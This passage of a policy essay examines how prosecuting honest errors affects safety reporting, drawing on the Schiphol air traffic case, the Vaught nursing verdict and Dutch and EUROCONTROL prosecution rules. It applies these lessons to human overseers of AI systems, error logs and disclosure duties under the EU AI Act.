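The 50% fall in Dutch controllers' reports is still the main numerical evidence that prosecutions reduce reporting. The article on the Schiphol case places the fall during the years of legal proceedings, whereas LVNL (2024) writes that reports "tumbled" after the convictions in 2002. LVNL also calls the case one of the few of its kind reported among air traffic control organisations, so the same fall may not follow every prosecution.

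EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial System* (2008) mentions evidence that a prosecution after an accident does not make people less willing to report incidents. Perhaps staff expect a criminal investigation when people have died but are shocked when a prosecutor pursues a near miss like the one at Schiphol. The guidance also mentions controllers who admit they report an incident only when someone else, such as the pilot, might report it.

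For *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (2024), Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at an American hospital after the Vaught verdict. All eight thought publicity about such cases might affect how promptly nurses report errors. Some had faced discipline, or threats of it, over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they hadn't reported them. The study is small and didn't count reports, so it shows that these nurses were afraid but not how many errors they didn't report.

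The verdict may also have changed how nurses work. One nurse told KFF Health News that she would no longer override a cabinet for anything beyond basic saline, even if this delayed a patient's care. An AI overseer who drew the same lesson might stop overruling the system, which is a large part of the job.

### Agreements with prosecutors

The Netherlands responded to the Schiphol case by changing its law and agreeing on rules with prosecutors. Regulation 376/2014 later required every member state to make such arrangements in advance between its aviation and justice authorities. The main Dutch rules are:

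- Prosecutors don't normally see error reports. A bureau within the aviation authority reads them and passes on only those that suggest intent or gross negligence, as the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Decision* (2023) explains.
- If prosecutors bring a case, they may not use the report as evidence against the person who wrote it. They may use it against other people.
- After a mandatory report, they need a judge's permission to demand material from a company's internal safety investigation.
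- The bureau, the prosecutor and the industry meet four times a year to discuss borderline cases.

LVNL credits this system with building trust and says that prosecutors have brought no cases in commercial aviation for more than ten years. LVNL presumably means cases about operational mistakes, since Dutch prosecutors do punish airline crew for drinking.

The filter can protect a pilot's report as intended and still leave an unsafe pilot flying. A 77-year-old private pilot took off from a taxiway with two passengers and barely cleared an aircraft carrying 11 people. The bureau saw no sign of gross negligence in the report, so it didn't tell the prosecutor, and the aviation authority believed it had no power to act. The pilot kept flying. More than a year later, a second report described a dangerous landing by the same pilot, and the bureau referred the matter to the prosecutor. The pilot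 then gave up his licence, and the prosecutor dropped the case.

EUROCONTROL has tried to spread the approach, and in 2012 its member states endorsed a model prosecution policy based on Dutch and British practice. EUROCONTROL's *Model for a Policy Regarding Criminal Investigation and Prosecution* (2022) advises prosecutors to gather their own evidence and not to use error reports against individuals. Where national law allows, it advises them not to prosecute someone who acted as a reasonable person would have in the same circumstances. It also advises them to get help from independent experts, and EUROCONTROL keeps a list of experienced pilots and controllers for this purpose.

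States decide whether to adopt the model policy. It leaves prosecutors free to pursue gross negligence, though it notes that Europe has no agreed definition of the term. EUROCONTROL's Just Culture Manifesto, a set of five commitments for all industries, has a similar limit, because it commits to keeping reporters' identities confidential "unless required by law".

Kentucky went further in 2024 and gave healthcare workers immunity from criminal liability for harm they cause through their work, except for conduct such as wilful or malicious acts. Workers no longer have to fear prosecution for an honest error, but a patient's family can't expect a criminal court to establish what happened.

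### What secrecy can hide

A strong objection to just culture is that it was designed around the person who made the mistake. Someone who was injured, or whose mother died, may want to know what happened and may need compensation. They never agreed to give up either so that an organisation could collect better reports.

Murphey's death shows how an organisation can benefit from silence. The hospital did not report the error to regulators, although the law required it to. It told the medical examiner's office that she had died of natural causes, and a settlement barred her family from discussing her death publicly. WBIR's *Vanderbilt didn’t tell medical examiner about deadly medication error, feds say* reports that, according to federal investigators, a hospital doctor apparently dismissed any medication error as "hearsay". The hospital maintained in Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments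 on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* that it told the family as soon as it confirmed the error.

A state investigator testified that the health department thought the hospital bore "a heavy burden of responsibility", but the hospital received no punishment and only Vaught stood trial. This secrecy did not come from a just-culture scheme, but a hospital that wanted to hide a death could misuse such a scheme's confidentiality rules in much the same way.

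EUROCONTROL found more extreme measures when it surveyed national practices for its 2008 guidance: safety databases designed to "disappear" if a prosecutor asked for them, and investigations that continued until it was too late to prosecute. It recommended neither. These measures may protect controllers, but they also destroy or delay evidence that an injured passenger might need.

Criminal trials don't necessarily give families what they want either. At Vaught's sentencing, Murphey's son said his mother would not have wanted the nurse to go to prison, while Murphey's widower wanted the maximum sentence. People who make policy on behalf of victims have to allow for such disagreements.

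### Opening the facts without exposing the reporter

One reply is to keep the facts open and protect only the reporter's account. Murphey's family would be entitled to know which drug she received, how the nurse got it and what the hospital knew about the cabinets. They would not automatically get a confidential report explaining what the nurse had been thinking. Open facts also help other hospitals. *A failure in the medication delivery system* describes how Henry Ford Health, another American hospital system, used public information about Murphey's death to improve its own medication safety.

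If a nurse is the only witness, her protected report may contain facts that a family can't get anywhere else. The organisation should then have to establish those facts separately and disclose them, for example by interviewing her for a statement that the family can see. She would know from the start that this statement was not confidential.

Healthcare providers in England have had a legal duty of candour since 2014. When an unexpected incident seriously harms a patient, the provider must tell the patient or their family, explain what it knows and apologise. Because the duty falls on the organisation, a nurse can still report in confidence while the hospital speaks to the family.

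But candour towards the family alone would not have been enough in Nashville. If the hospital's statement is true, the hospital told the family about the error but kept it from regulators, who could have warned other hospitals. The hospital was already breaking a legal duty to report, so another duty would have helped only if somebody had enforced it. A good rule would require hospitals to tell regulators as well as families, and would forbid settlements that stop families from discussing the facts.

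Restorative just culture offers a third reply, in which the people involved meet. In 2019, a Dutch pilot flew low over a runway and nearly hit an aircraft with a student and an instructor on board. The prosecutor considered this gross negligence but urged the pilot to contact the other pilot first. The pilot expressed regret and arranged a training flight to help the other pilot regain confidence. The pilot also agreed to share the lessons at a flying club, and the prosecutor then dropped the case. The other pilot, who had wanted a fine, considered the matter resolved.

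Bram Couteaux and Anthony Smoker, who studied this approach for EUROCONTROL's magazine, found that three pilots who had accepted the offer felt it was fairer than a fine. All three had taken responsibility, though, and prosecutors did not make the offer to others who denied responsibility. A meeting also can't replace compensation. In another Dutch case, the prosecutor agreed to drop charges over a collision between two paramotors only if the pilot paid for nearly €3,000 of damage.

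### When the AI system keeps the record

An AI overseer's report is rarely the only evidence of an error, because the system keeps a log whether or not anyone reports a mistake. In the benefits office, this makes it easier to disclose the facts while protecting the caseworker's report, since a family could learn from the log that the AI had misread a payslip.

The log could also make the caseworker look worse than they deserve, because it might show that they approved the file after 40 seconds but not that the office had given them a quota of 600 files a day. If a court sees the approval time, it should also see the quota and any complaints about it. Otherwise the office could satisfy the demand for openness by handing over only the evidence against its employee.

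The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs could be far too short, since the Dutch prosecutor took two years to charge the controllers. Once an office learns of a harmful error, it should keep the relevant logs until the people affected have had time to bring a claim.

The authorities that enforce the AI Act can demand information from companies, so they may also hold evidence. Article 78 requires them to keep information confidential, mainly to protect interests such as trade secrets, but it does not remove any duty to provide information under national criminal law.

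Suppose the dispatcher who accepted the wrong ranking of a man with chest pain gives the ambulance service a frank account, and it ends up in the authority's file. Article 78 would probably not keep this account from a prosecutor. But if the man's family asked the authority for technical details that the provider considered a trade secret, the same article could be cited to refuse them. It would be fairer to both the dispatcher and the family if the law protected the account from prosecutors and let the family see the technical details.

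Unlike European aviation law, the AI Act doesn't require its authorities to make advance agreements with prosecutors. A member state could still arrange this for fatal cases, starting from the Dutch rules. It would need prosecutors who understand automation bias, or who can at least consult experts who do. Dutch prosecutors launched a European network for aviation prosecutors in September 2025, which could help countries share such expertise.

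Murphey's family knew that she had died, but a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly ranked last may get an ordinary rejection and never suspect an error. Once the AI Act's postponed duties apply, employers will have to tell applicants that they use such a system, and applicants will be able to ask for an explanation of its role in a decision that seriously affects them. But neither rule requires a recruiter who discovers the mistake a month later to tell the applicant.

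A duty of candour would therefore be even more useful here than in a hospital. After finding the 70 wrong approvals, the benefits office could write to every family, explain that the AI had counted back pay as regular income, and say how it would repay them. An employer has less reason to volunteer the truth to a rejected applicant, because the job may be gone and the letter could prompt a discrimination claim.

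Legislators could give employers a reason to tell people about serious errors that affected them by making the confidentiality of error reports depend on it. An employer that found a serious error and told nobody affected could not then use confidentiality to keep its own analysis out of court. The recruiter who reported the error should stay protected, because it was the employer that decided to stay silent.
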